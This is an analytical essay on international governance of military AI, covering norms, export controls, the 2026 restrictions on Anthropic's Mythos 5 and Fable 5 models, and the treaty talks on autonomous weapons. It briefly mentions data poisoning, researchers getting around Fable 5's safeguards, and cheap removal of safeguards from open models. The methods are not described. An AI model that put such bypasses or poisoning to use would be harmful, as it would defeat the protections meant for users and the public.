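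The arithmetic is the same as for the carrier. Suppose an inventor needs five years longer than its rival to reorganise. If the rival waits one year for civilian technology, the inventor ends up four years behind. If the rival waits ten years for specialised technology, the inventor stays five years ahead.

Events since then support parts of both scenarios. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that the US military's AI strategy for 2026 calls for putting the most advanced models into operational use within 30 days of their public release, and that American forces used Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, in targeting operations in Iran. This fits the civilian scenario, because the military is relying on models that companies release to the public. Data from real combat, however, is scarce. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's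 Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its military AI on battlefield data, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). Britain has a large AI industry but still needed an army at war to supply this data. So the models seem to be mostly civilian and the data partly military, although military data can also spread through agreements between friendly countries.

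Horowitz's argument applies only to "narrow" AI, which does one task. He accepted that a general system, able to work in many fields and write other algorithms, could give the first state to build it a large advantage, but he doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to make the advantage permanent. Today's general-purpose models already work in many fields and write software, so whether he was right matters much more now than it did in 2018.

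He also expects security dilemmas whether leads are lasting or short. States rush when leads last because they fear never catching up, and when leads are short because they want to avoid falling behind the group. Unlike those who put rivalry first, he thinks this group is large.

### Invention and diffusion within a country

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies a similar idea within a single country. In his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he distinguished innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through an economy. A country that is good at producing breakthroughs but poor at spreading them has a "diffusion deficit", and observers who count its patents and research papers will overrate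 it. Ding argues that observers overrated the Soviet Union after the Second World War for this reason, and that they have been doing the same with China.

To measure the deficit, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion. The quality of a country's top three universities counted towards innovation, for example, while links between universities and businesses counted towards diffusion. China's average world ranking was close to that of the United States for innovation (13.8 against 11.9) but much worse for diffusion (47.2 against 26.9).

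The result depends on which indicators go into which group, and the data predate capable language models. Ding also told the senators that the argument was mainly about economic growth and had less bearing on military power, where a focus on breakthroughs may be justified. A narrower point still applies to armies, which is that a military may be quick to field its first advanced system but slow to adopt it across its branches and units. A general can order every brigade to use a piece of software, while a government can't do the same with small businesses, but the brigades still need people who understand it.

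Ding recommends training many more people to a good standard and funding institutions that help small firms adopt AI, instead of concentrating on a few elite laboratories. For an army, the equivalent is training instructors, technicians and competent buyers, who are also the people it needs to use AI safely.

### What safer use involves

Horowitz points out that the more states stand to gain from AI, the harder it becomes to agree on binding rules for it, so states have to rely more on informal norms and measures that build trust. Most of the proposals are in two voluntary texts. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and had a version with ten measures by that November. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also began in February 2023, in The Hague. The third summit,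 in A Coruña, Spain, produced a more detailed text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026).

Testing is central to both. Under the Declaration, states should give each system explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously within those uses for as long as it is in service. Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that these measures depend on each other, since a system with a clear purpose is easier to test properly. Tests should be stricter when the possible failure is worse, and a system that keeps learning after deployment needs monitoring in case its safety features degrade. *Pathways to Action* adds certification for particular uses, where appropriate. Under such a scheme, an army with software certified to find vehicles in open desert would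 have to test it again before using it in a city.

Before a weapon enters service, a government's lawyers conduct a legal review to check whether its forces could use it without breaking the law of war. AI makes this harder because the lawyers need to know how the system behaves, so the quality of their review is limited by the quality of the testing.

Training is for the people who operate the system or approve its use. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and accept its recommendations without thinking. Under the Declaration, operators and commanders should understand a system's limits well enough to judge when to rely on it. *Pathways to Action* also recommends a period of familiarisation before operational use, and the involvement of military personnel in development and testing, while the design can still be changed.

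Some of the measures are meant to deal with failures that other precautions don't prevent. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have serious consequences, and forces should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. *Pathways to Action* also recommends audit trails and incident reports, so that forces can find out why a system failed.

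Defences address the capabilities that hostile states and armed groups already have. *Pathways to Action* calls on states to protect their data against theft and "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, and it mentions terrorist groups as possible attackers. This is the least developed part of the programme. Neither text covers physical defence, such as jamming or shooting down drones, which an army facing cheap autonomous weapons would probably want first.

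Capacity-building means helping states that lack the expertise to do all this. *Pathways to Action* proposes regional centres, exchanges of good practice and technology cooperation that takes account of developing countries' needs. Many governments will buy military AI rather than build it, so the purchase is the important moment for them. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Arguello (2026) gives them five questions to settle before signing a contract, and advice on checking suppliers, making systems auditable, reporting incidents and retiring equipment securely. Arguello also warns that a state that buys the software can become dependent on the seller. Such help may speed up the spread of military AI as well as make it safer.

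### The Declaration and the summits

Support for the Political Declaration grew quickly at first. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it, and later that month Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the number at 47. By March 2024 it was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At a meeting hosted by the US State Department that month, the endorsing states planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. DefenseScoop (2024) reported close to 60 endorsements by late October.

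The Declaration depended on American leadership, and the United States has since suspended its efforts, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The text, which was never legally binding, remains in place, but someone else now needs to help endorsers carry it out. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggest that the summits should take on some of this work.

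The Netherlands started the summits and middle-sized powers have hosted them. Companies and researchers have attended alongside governments. About 60 states endorsed the outcome of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and about 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the second, in Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed the Seoul text. China sent a representative but did not endorse the text, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others in Seoul*. In A Coruña, on 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

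The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military* gives two explanations for the fall. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing joint statements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If the first explanation is right, signatures should recover when relations do, whereas the second implies that the text lost support because its policies had become more concrete. Support has recovered somewhat. An undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names 45 endorsers, including Japan, Kenya, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

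Some of the discussion has moved to the United Nations, which held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend. In its *Explanation of vote* against the resolution that set up the meeting, it had rejected any UN attempt "to assert control over AI" but welcomed engagement with other countries outside the UN. It still didn't sign at the A Coruña summit, which was outside the UN. During the Geneva meetings, the UN's disarmament research institute opened a centre on AI, peace and security, whose tasks include capacity-building.

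### Whether voluntary rules can work

An obvious objection is that voluntary rules constrain only the governments that choose to follow them. *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (Csernatoni, 2024) describes the Declaration and the summits as non-binding coalitions built around watered-down or abstract norms. The wording of *Pathways to Action* partly supports this. Governments are to share information "where consistent with national security" and certify systems "where appropriate", and they decide for themselves when those conditions apply.

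The American reversal is stronger evidence, because the United States wrote the Declaration. The commitment was voluntary, and the world's leading military power kept it for about as long as its government wanted to. Ariga quotes the 2026 US strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Those who favour this approach reply that most new adopters lack the knowledge to use AI safely more than the will to do so. Horowitz and Kahn write that militaries want to work out how to use AI safely and effectively, but many are deploying it under a patchwork of policies, if they have any, with little chance to learn from others. At the United Nations in autumn 2025, the Netherlands observed that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing their national approaches. An army that is still learning has no reason to resist good advice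 on testing, since an untested system may fail in battle or kill the army's own soldiers.

Know-how can also change what a government wants. In the testing game described earlier, expecting more harm from accidents was enough to make each side willing to finish testing if the other did. If an army underestimates how often its AI will fail, training that corrects this could have the same effect without a treaty or inspections.

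The reply is plausible for new adopters, but the evidence for it comes mostly from people who run or advise such programmes. Nobody seems to have measured how much unsafe use is due to ignorance rather than unwillingness. New adopters also ask for more than advice. NDTV reported that India called for equitable access to AI for developing countries at the Geneva exchanges, which is a request for the technology as well as for help in using it safely.

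The reply is much weaker for experienced militaries. Cole and Wilkinson describe an American strike on a school in Iran that allegedly relied on outdated data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people checking it missed the error. The United States had known for years how to write rules on testing, training and oversight, and had urged other countries to adopt them, but if the reports are right, it lacked the time or the inclination to apply them.

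Governments could give voluntary standards more force without a treaty. Cole and Wilkinson want Britain to make testing of military AI mandatory for its own forces, whatever other countries do. Ariga proposes using Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and other inputs for AI. Its members could deny access to shared computing power or joint projects to states that ignored common standards for testing and incident reports. The Netherlands and South Korea, which have led the summits, also have key roles in Pax Silica, and the Dutch make equipment that advanced chip factories depend on. But the proposal needs the agreement of the United States, whose strategy puts speed ahead of the safeguards its partners would be asking for.

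## The view that supply should be restricted

Pax Silica could give its members leverage only because a few countries make things that everyone else needs. Advocates of restricting supply would use that position directly, by refusing to sell the most important inputs to states and groups they distrust. Their argument is about the most capable AI systems, which depend on top chips, the machines that make those chips, and the weights (trained parameters) of the best models.

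Only a few companies make each of these inputs. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) oppose treating AI like nuclear technology, but they agree that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips. One American company, Nvidia, dominates chip design, and TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. If a handful of governments agreed, they could largely decide who gets the newest hardware.

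### What a delay is worth

Horowitz and Kahn argue that export controls give a country only a window of time before its competitors catch up. Advocates can accept this, because even a year or two might be enough for defences and rules to improve. How long the window lasts depends partly on how fast AI becomes more efficient. Let R be the leader's computing power divided by the restricted state's, and let g be the factor by which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability each year. Then

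delay in years = log R / log g

Suppose the leader has four times as much computing power as the restricted state. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, the restricted state reaches that capability two years after the leader. If it falls to a third each year, the delay is about 1.3 years, and if it falls to a tenth, about seven months. These illustrative figures assume that both sides know the same methods and that neither side's number of chips changes. If someone steals or publishes the leader's model weights, the delay ends at once.

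Anthropic's handling of its Mythos 5 model shows how a delay can help defenders. The model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, so the company first gave it to a small set of companies and governments, which could look for weaknesses in their own systems (Hindustan Times, *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*). Software firms can fix many flaws in a few months. Armies take longer to buy defences against drones, and governments take longer still to negotiate rules, so a short delay helps them less.

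### Deterrence and non-proliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a prominent case for denial and a separate argument about deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The deterrence argument is that if one superpower came close to building an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might corrupt the training run, attack the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It doesn't require anyone to withhold chips from a superpower, because the threat of sabotage deters governments from attempting such a project.

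Hendrycks and colleagues argue for non-proliferation to limit what "rogue actors" can do. They use the term for terrorist groups and small pariah states, which threats deter less reliably. Governments would track chips, companies would guard their model weights, and hosted models would refuse dangerous requests. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect companies to keep weights from a superpower's spies. They think the attempt would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

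The two arguments overlap only where a rogue regime with a large stock of smuggled chips could upset the standoff between the superpowers. Otherwise the case for denial is narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and build drones at home, so they give no reason to keep military AI from most armies. The case for denial also fits American policy poorly, since the main target of US chip controls is China, a superpower. Hendrycks and colleagues blur the distinction between rogue regimes and superpowers when they use a buyer in Singapore rerouting chips to China as an example of smuggling.

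Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the recipient, and owners would have to report every later move. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to help confirm that old chips had gone out of use. Chips could also check their own location by exchanging signals with known landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a landmark within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. A chip in the wrong country could then shut down. They expect such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

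To show that chips matter, advocates of restriction cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This is good evidence for general-purpose models, but weaker evidence for a small program that recognises vehicles in drone footage, which an army can train with far fewer chips.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the American system, which reaches further than most. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090, and computers that contain them are under 4A090. One of the main measures BIS uses to classify chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform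 about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A measure like this can cover a new chip that the list doesn't name.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Shipping to a different country doesn't always remove the requirement. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains.

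BIS then decides whether to grant the licence. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses nearly every application, while under case-by-case review it may approve a sale on conditions. In January 2026 it adopted case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than the H100. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the buyer must screen its own customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the sale must not reduce supply to US customers. The government can therefore replace a near-ban with conditional sales without changing the law.

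After delivery, officials can carry out end-use checks to see whether the goods are where the licence says they should be. Companies that break the rules face penalties. Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker, sent machines worth about $126 million to South Korea for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the US Entity List, without a licence. In February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed.

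The controls also apply to goods made outside the United States. A foreign product may need an American licence if enough of its content, generally 25 per cent, is controlled American content (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, *Mind the Gap*, 2024). The foreign direct product rule covers some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. This rule lets the United States restrict chips made in Taiwan. It also applied to foreign-made sensors and car software worth about $72 million that the German company Bosch supplied to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36 million.

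### The AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted sales of the machinery for making them. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 during President Biden's last days in office, would have extended chip controls to most of the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three groups of countries under the rule: a small set of close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, most countries could have bought chips up to a national cap, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could have expected refusal.

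The basic cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre operators could get permission to exceed it if they met Washington's security conditions, so the rule restricted supply but also rewarded countries for protecting their computing power.

The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a country that pooled its full basic allowance of 50,000 could have reached that total in about two months. The cap would have kept such a country well behind companies with far more chips, but it would not have stopped it from training large models.

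The control extended to models trained abroad on American-controlled hardware, but open-weight models were exempt, so a developer could escape it by publishing the weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this exemption created a perverse incentive. Countries in the middle group would have had a reason to turn to open models, where Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are strong.

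Khlaaf and colleagues wrote before the rule appeared, but they criticised the same 10^26 threshold when the United States used it for reporting requirements, because almost no model reached it in 2024 and smaller models could match some larger ones. Their more serious criticism is that the threshold misses much of the AI that armies already use. Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used to select targets in Gaza, are not large general-purpose models. Khlaaf and colleagues also note that an adversary can partly copy a closed model by collecting its answers and training another model on them.

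They would restrict data instead, by removing personal information from the training data of commercial models and limiting the sale of data useful for surveillance and targeting. Britain's interest in Ukraine's battlefield data suggests that data can be a scarce military input. But data is as easy to copy as weights, so a government that can't contain weights will struggle to restrict data.

### Repeal and export promotion

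On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. The Trump administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". BIS promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), but the Commerce Department withdrew a draft in March 2026. Since the government never enforced the rule, nobody knows whether national caps would have worked.

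Meanwhile, the administration set up a programme by executive order in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI systems, including chips, models and applications. It hopes that countries using American technology won't turn to China, and that the United States will keep some influence over how they use it. This approach seeks control by making customers dependent on the technology rather than by denying them access to it.

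The two can combine, as they did for the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 BIS let the UAE's government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to invest in American data centres and other AI infrastructure. The same announcement removed restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programmes. Miller & Chevalier (2026) observe that Washington once used export controls mainly for national security but increasingly uses them as a tool of foreign policy. A supplier that trades access for other favours may arm a partner that a stricter risk test would have excluded.

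### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to particular AI models, the first known case of its doing so, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and researchers at Amazon had found a way around them. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

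On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company had added a safeguard against the method Amazon found, and it agreed to work with the government on future releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement.

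The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allows this. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself. A Fable user receives answers but not the model's weights. The government could reply that a rival can use those answers to train a copy. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

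Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a wider shift from controlling who possesses a technology to controlling who may use it. A supplier can cut off use much more easily than possession.

| Input | Can suppliers refuse it? | Can they withdraw it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Yes, because there are few makers | Partly, by withholding parts and servicing |
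| Top chips | Yes, because there are few makers | Only if the chips contain a working lock |
| Closed weights | Yes, unless someone steals them | No |
| Access to a hosted model | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Open weights | No, once the developer publishes them | No |

This makes hosted models attractive to a government that wants control, but risky for a foreign army that relies on them. The June order made no exception for citizens of allied countries. An ally planning to use an American model in its headquarters now has to consider that Washington could cut off access with a letter.

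### The rules at the end of 2026

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and closed a gap in the chip controls. Before then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could sometimes rent them in another country's data centre. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

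Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what training a leading model requires. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a large order between sites. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Katten interprets the rule to mean that if a customer won't say who uses its data centre, the supplier must assume it will provide those companies with more than the limit.

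The rule also requires licences for exports to more countries. Exporters already needed them for about 40, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They now also need them for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Washington sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Exports to the UAE also need a licence, unless the buyer is approved. Chip factories now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved or authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this will disrupt designers in Israel.

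These rules are looser than the 2025 design for most countries, because they contain no national caps, but stricter for Chinese companies that rent computing power. They also removed the control on model weights, so at the end of 2026 the United States has no general export control on the weights of advanced models. BIS can still send another letter like the one to Anthropic. The November rule is provisional, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days from the start date to obtain a licence.

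### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Restricting supply worked better against nuclear weapons than against most technologies, so advocates of restriction often look to the nuclear regime as a model. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so the United States can help nearly 50 countries with nuclear energy while asking them to give up the steps that lead to a bomb. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that helps chemists find drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent.

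They also argue that AI has too many makers for its supply to be restricted. Companies built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. Many models one generation behind the best are free to download, and users can cheaply remove their safeguards. Klyman and Piliero would therefore restrain behaviour, with agreements like the one on incidents at sea, and leave the technology largely unrestricted. The number of companies is a weaker objection than the free downloads, because a government can still give orders to companies in its territory, as happened with Anthropic.

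Those who favour controls reply that chips are different from models. The 2024 study *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* identifies four properties that make chips governable. Authorities can detect large stocks of them, keep them from particular users and measure their power, and only a few companies supply them. Algorithms and trained models lack these advantages. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can restrict computing power, and so limit who builds the most advanced models, but they doubt that anyone can stop those models from spreading afterwards.

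*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced chips intended to keep states with weak safety and security from training frontier models. Tracking could begin with a unique identity for each chip, an international registry and audits of every transfer. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation for border guards to detect. The nuclear regime also took decades to build, and AI is developing much faster.

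A treaty would need a political bargain as well as a way to count chips. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that this history can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. On one account that Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. "Chips for Peace", a proposal for AI, is meant to provide a bargain by sharing the benefits of AI with countries that join and withholding chips from those that don't.

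Horowitz and Kahn raise a different problem, which is that the military value of AI rises gradually with its quality, whereas even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. This partly supports restricting supply, because leaky controls on AI can still keep a hostile army a generation behind, while a single leak may mean that nuclear controls have failed. But it also means an army can get much of what it wants without the best system. If open models are good enough for intelligence, logistics and autonomous weapons, as Horowitz and Kahn think they may be, many states will have little reason to seek the chips that suppliers are trying to withhold.

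## The view that one set of rules should bind every state

Supporters of the humanitarian view think the same prohibitions should apply to the United States and to the fortieth country to buy autonomous weapons, because what a weapon does to the people near it doesn't depend on who owns it. They therefore reject the division that a supplier regime makes between states that may have a technology and states that may not. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 states in favour of binding rules.

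Supporters hope that one rule would restrain both arms racing and the spread of weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) quotes a UN General Assembly resolution, passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, which lists both an emerging arms race and proliferation among the dangers of autonomous weapons. If two rivals both give up a weapon, neither needs it to match the other. If most other states give it up too, fewer will adopt it, and those that do will harm their reputations. A universal rule also avoids the Soviet Union's complaint about the Baruch Plan, that it would preserve the leading state's dominance.

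The proposed treaty covers only autonomous weapons, so it would not regulate most military AI. Software that suggests targets for people to approve, such as Project Maven, would probably fall outside it, even if those people approve nearly every suggestion.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

The treaty would ban certain autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and monitors compliance with them, has set out what the ban and the regulations should cover. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and a commander who can't predict what a weapon will hit can't ensure that it hits only lawful targets.

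The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon that attacks when it senses a person. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would pose no risk of attacking one. It also worries that police forces would use these weapons and armed groups would acquire them.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a bus that carries troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon, which this rule would protect. The bus is a lawful target for only part of the day, and an autonomous weapon might strike it after the troops have left. A tank's purpose doesn't change in this way. Armies would also have to keep human judgement and control over these weapons and test them in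 realistic, changing conditions.

A weapon that targets tanks still kills their crews, so the ban on targeting people would mainly protect people on foot. It would also leave armies free to build autonomous weapons against ships, aircraft and armour, which are probably the weapons major powers most want for fighting each other. That makes the treaty easier for them to accept, but much of their rivalry could continue within the rules.

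### The lesson from nuclear history

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Matthijs Maas, who compared military AI with nuclear weapons while at the University of Copenhagen, concludes that norms can slow or counter proliferation once states build them into institutions. A government that wants a forbidden weapon then has to break a promise or withdraw from a treaty, and either step draws attention.

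Maas also credits "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem and can persuade governments to act on it. During the Cold War, scientists from both blocs met at the Pugwash conferences and discussed limits on nuclear weapons before their governments agreed to any. The lawyers, officers and engineers who have spent years discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva could play a similar part.

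Several things besides norms slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Bomb fuel is hard to make, suppliers withheld the equipment, and many countries that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's instead. Most military AI has no equivalent of bomb fuel, so slowing its spread would depend more on a norm against it.

Maas's third lesson is that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex systems produce however careful their operators are. Maas therefore considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. This is a problem for the half of the treaty that regulates systems rather than banning them, because that half depends on human control, and it is also an argument for banning more systems.

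### The expert group's report

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In late 2023 they told a group of government experts to write the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

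The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript. The report confirms that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, calls for control and human judgement in their use, and lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

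It also contains an agreed definition, which the talks had failed to produce for years. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group did not adopt proposals to define the weapons by their designers' purpose. By the chair's explanation, commanders who identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it have chosen the targets, but a weapon counts as autonomous if they give it only a category, such as tanks, and it finds the targets itself.

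States made concessions to reach agreement. In August the ICRC had called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations and listed the clauses that had to stay, including the ban on using weapons with unpredictable effects. After the report was adopted, Brazil said that the final version fell short of recognising this prohibition and no longer required the weapons to be reliable and predictable. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. France and Spain said the report kept the two-part structure, but Cuba said it had been lost.

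### What governments wanted

At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. It was willing to renew the expert group's mandate as long as the group remained a forum for discussion, and it opposed moving the subject anywhere else.

The United States praised the report, particularly the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. It wanted several more years of work, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Under its proposal, governments would clarify how existing law applies and voluntarily share how they follow it. The American statement did not mention binding rules, but ThePrint had reported in March that the United States and Russia both opposed them because they considered existing law sufficient. Others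 reply that existing law places duties on states and individuals, not machines, and may leave nobody accountable when a machine makes the choice.

In a short statement, China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not say whether the rules should be binding. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert calls this position strategically ambiguous because China has supported some kind of ban on and off while its army tries to automate nearly every aspect of warfare.

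Israel's position is clearest from its votes. Israel and China both abstained when a UN committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 2025 Israel voted with Russia and the United States against the broader resolution on military AI. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the same three countries as opponents of binding commitments in November.

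Other countries also resisted. India wanted deliberations to continue and warned against stigmatising new technology. A treaty meant to slow the spread of autonomous weapons needs exporters as well as the leading powers, and Turkey, whose companies export drones widely, put on record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. It also insisted that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data, which inspectors might one day want to see.

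Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand all asked for a mandate to negotiate, and Brazil and New Zealand specified that the result should be binding. Panama doubted that another round of discussion was worth the cost and proposed limiting it to five days. Even Ukraine, which has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

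A 2025 vote on nuclear weapons suggests that a state can agree on a rule with a rival and still oppose it in a forum open to every state. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that 118 states voted to demand human control over nuclear command systems. Nine voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. A year earlier, the United States and China had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2025 resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear arsenals, which may explain some of the opposition.

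### The vote in October and the conference in November

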